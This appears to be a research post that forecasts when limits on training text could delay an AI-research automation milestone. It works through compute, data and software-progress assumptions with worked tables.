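For example, 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP on a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This assumes two operations per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. About 770,000 such tasks would use as much compute as the model's pretraining.

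In this formula, doubling the number of tasks doubles the compute instead of quadrupling it. Longer attempts also use more compute without adding data, so training on the same tasks can use more compute each year, though the model may learn little from it.

Reinforcement learning needs its own data series, counted in tasks of a given quality. It also needs its own estimate of how more tasks affect capability, because no public scaling law shows how much a model gains from them when compute stays the same. Without that estimate, a forecaster can test different assumptions about the value of extra tasks but can't combine tasks and text in a single figure for data-equivalent compute.

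## A worked forecast with and without a data limit

The forecast below shows how much a data limit could delay a milestone that needs 100,000 times more effective compute than today's best models have. The figures are illustrative because they assume constant growth rates, which nobody knows precisely.

### When text would start to limit training

The usual estimate is that 300 trillion tokens of text are usable for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimum for dense models, that is enough text for a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At 240 tokens per parameter, Nesov's estimate for very sparse models, it is enough for 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. Text becomes the limit when the largest training run exceeds the figure for its type of model.

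Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have passed the lower ceiling in mid-2026, but no known run did.

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used at most 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including reinforcement learning. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 for a 2027 frontier model.

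The table applies fivefold annual growth to several starting points.

| Size of the largest run | Starting date | Passes 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP | Passes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | July 2025 | Mid-2026 | Early 2028 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4 still the largest) | December 2026 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's guess) | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Late 2028 |
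| 10^26 FLOP (most Claude models of 2026) | December 2026 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Nesov's guess is probably the best guide to the frontier, and it puts the switch date between spring 2027 and late 2028. He now suspects that the optimal ratio for moderately sparse models is 60 tokens per parameter, half his earlier figure. At that ratio, the ceiling is 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which the largest run would pass in early 2028.

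The size of the stock adds more uncertainty than the growth rate does. At fourfold to sixfold growth, Nesov's run would reach the higher ceiling between the second half of 2028 and early 2029. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the low end of its 90% interval, very sparse models would have reached their ceiling before Grok 4. If it is 1,000 trillion, the high end, dense models would not reach theirs until 2030.

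Two other things could delay the switch. Reinforcement learning uses little of this text, so if it took up half the compute in every run, each date would be about five months later. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this source of growth could end after 2027. If it did, and developers did not make up for it with more chips, training runs would reach the higher ceiling about five months later.

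### The baseline forecast

In Kwa's model, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute could take AI from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 99%. This corresponds to 1/v = 2.5, where 1/v measures how slowly capability turns into automation.

The baseline uses the current rates in Kwa's note for METR, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, and the time to the milestone is:

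years = log(100,000) / log(13) = 4.5

Counting from the start of 2027, that is mid-2031. If the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, it would gain about 63 points over the same period.

The compute growth rate matches Epoch AI's estimate that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but it is lower than the fivefold annual trend for training runs. The baseline would be 3.6 years if compute in the model grew fivefold a year, and 4.8 years if growth slowed to twofold a year from 2029, roughly as Kwa assumes.

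### The same milestone with a data limit

The next table assumes that data limits training from the start. Where data still grows, it grows 1.3-fold a year. This supports 1.69-fold annual growth in training compute, because data-equivalent compute rises with the square of the amount of data. In the lower rows, part of software progress comes from better data, and those gains also stop.

The "strict limit" column treats compute beyond what the data supports as useless. The last column uses the scaling law to estimate the remaining gain from training larger models on the same text.

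| Case | Growth in usable training compute | Growth in software | Growth in effective compute | Years, strict limit | Years, larger models help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data limit | 2.6× | 5× | 13× | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Data grows 1.3-fold | 1.69× | 5× | 8.45× | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Data stops | 1× | 5× | 5× | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Data grows 1.3-fold, half of software progress stops | 1.69× | 2.24× | 3.78× | 8.7 | 7.0 |
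| Data stops, half of software progress stops | 1× | 2.24× | 2.24× | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Data grows 1.3-fold, two-thirds of software progress stops | 1.69× | 1.74× | 2.93× | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Data stops, two-thirds of software progress stops | 1× | 1.74× | 1.74× | 20.9 | 13.7 |

The growth figures are annual and describe the strict limit. All shares are in logarithms, so losing half of fivefold growth leaves the square root of 5, or 2.24. The two-thirds share comes from the yearly gains of 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes in the recipe-and-corpus experiment:

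data's share = log(1.51) / [log(1.51) + log(1.24)] = 0.66

That leaves 34% of software progress, or 5^0.34 = 1.74-fold growth a year.

If text stops growing but software keeps improving at its full rate, the baseline lengthens by 2.7 years under the strict limit but only about nine months under the scaling law. Losing half of software progress as well adds another 7.1 years under the strict limit and 4.4 under the scaling law. Larger models can partly make up for a fixed amount of text, but in this calculation they don't restore any of the lost software gains.

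Gains from better data could also run out while text remained plentiful, for example if developers had already found the best ways to filter and rewrite it. Compute could then still grow 2.6-fold a year, but the milestone would take 6.5 years at a half share and 7.6 years at a two-thirds share.

### Why the split matters more than the stock of text

A larger stock of text delays the limit, and the split of software progress determines how much growth remains after that. The next table combines the two under the strict limit. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year from Nesov's run in January 2027, and both data growth and the gains from better data stop when the run reaches the ceiling.

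| Share of software progress that stops | Ceiling of 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP, reached after 5 months | Ceiling of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, reached after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years | 5.4 years |
| Half | 13.4 years | 7.7 years |
| Two-thirds | 19.3 years | 9.8 years |

If software progress continues in full, a 12-fold difference between the ceilings changes the forecast by only a year and a half. At the lower ceiling, raising the share of software progress that stops from none to half adds six and a half years. The stock of text matters much more when that share is large, because each year before the limit then replaces several years of very slow growth. If a forecaster has time to improve only one estimate, the share that stops is usually the better one to improve.

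The exception is a stock of data so large that AI reaches the milestone before using it up. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would need to be about 600 trillion tokens, which is well within the 90% interval. In that case the split would not matter for this milestone, though it would matter for a more distant one.

The evidence on the split is weak. The two-thirds share comes from small pretraining runs, the largest less than a hundred-millionth the size of Nesov's guess for January 2027. Dividing the joint gain instead puts data's share anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. At nine-tenths, the milestone would take 72 years if all gains from data stopped permanently, which mostly shows how extreme that assumption is.

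Small runs probably overstate data's share, because they miss much of the benefit of algorithms that work better at scale. If the yearly gain from recipes were 1.54-fold at the frontier, twice as large in logarithms as in small runs, and the gain from data stayed the same, data's share would fall from two-thirds to about half. That would cut the longest forecast in the main table from 20.9 years to about 14.

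Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10^26 FLOP"). But he was contrasting algorithms with compute, and may have counted better data as an algorithmic improvement. His statement therefore supports a high rate of software progress more clearly than a small share for data.

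### Which way the omitted effects push

The tables hold software growth constant, although weaker AI would automate less research. If AI starts out automating half of AI research tasks, then after 4.5 years at the table's rates it automates 99% of them in the baseline, about 95% if data stops, and 81% if half of software progress stops too. With returns to labour in the middle of Kwa's range, research output would be about 30% below the baseline in the 95% case and 46% below it in the 81% case. Slower automation therefore lengthens the data-limited forecasts relative to the baseline.

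Scale-dependent algorithms have an effect in the same direction. If a data shortage stops developers from usefully enlarging their training runs, they also lose the extra benefit these algorithms would have brought. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the effect on an intelligence explosion is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training compute changes little in that time.

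Compute freed for experiments shortens the forecast, though probably not by much. If the final training run takes a tenth of research compute and a developer moves all of it to experiments, experiment compute rises by 11%. At the middle of Kwa's range for returns to compute, software progress would speed up by about 7.5%, shortening the forecast from 7.2 years to 6.7. The forecast would shorten more for a company that uses a larger share of its compute on final runs.

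Usable synthetic data could shorten the forecast much more. If a 1% rise in effective compute increases the supply of useful data by 0.1%, every forecast in which data would otherwise stop growing becomes 20% shorter. The 7.2-year forecast falls to 5.7 years, and the 14.3-year forecast falls to 11.4. If the supply of data instead rose by 0.19% and software kept its full rate, data would keep up with compute and the delay would disappear.

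Better ways of reusing text would also help. The last column of the main table allows for larger models but not for repetition, stronger weight decay or ensembles. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) combine all of these. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, they recommend an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule would give. That budget is about 13,000 times the compute of an ordinary run on the same text. The recommendation is a long extrapolation, since they checked their rule for training settings at only 16 times the compute they had used to fit it.

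The tables also leave out gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. At 14 points a year, a 10-point gain equals almost nine months of progress. A ceiling based on text doesn't limit such gains, though a shortage of good tasks could.

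The assumed rate of software progress may already be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

If effective compute likewise grew twice as fast as in the baseline, measured in doublings, it would grow 169-fold a year and reach the milestone in 2.2 years. If all of the extra growth came from software, the milestone would take 2.8 years with no growth in data, and 5.5 years if half of software progress stopped as well. Even at this pace, then, losing that half would delay the milestone by almost three years. McCandlish said that Anthropic had redacted details of what was driving the speedup, according to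 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much of it depended on better data.
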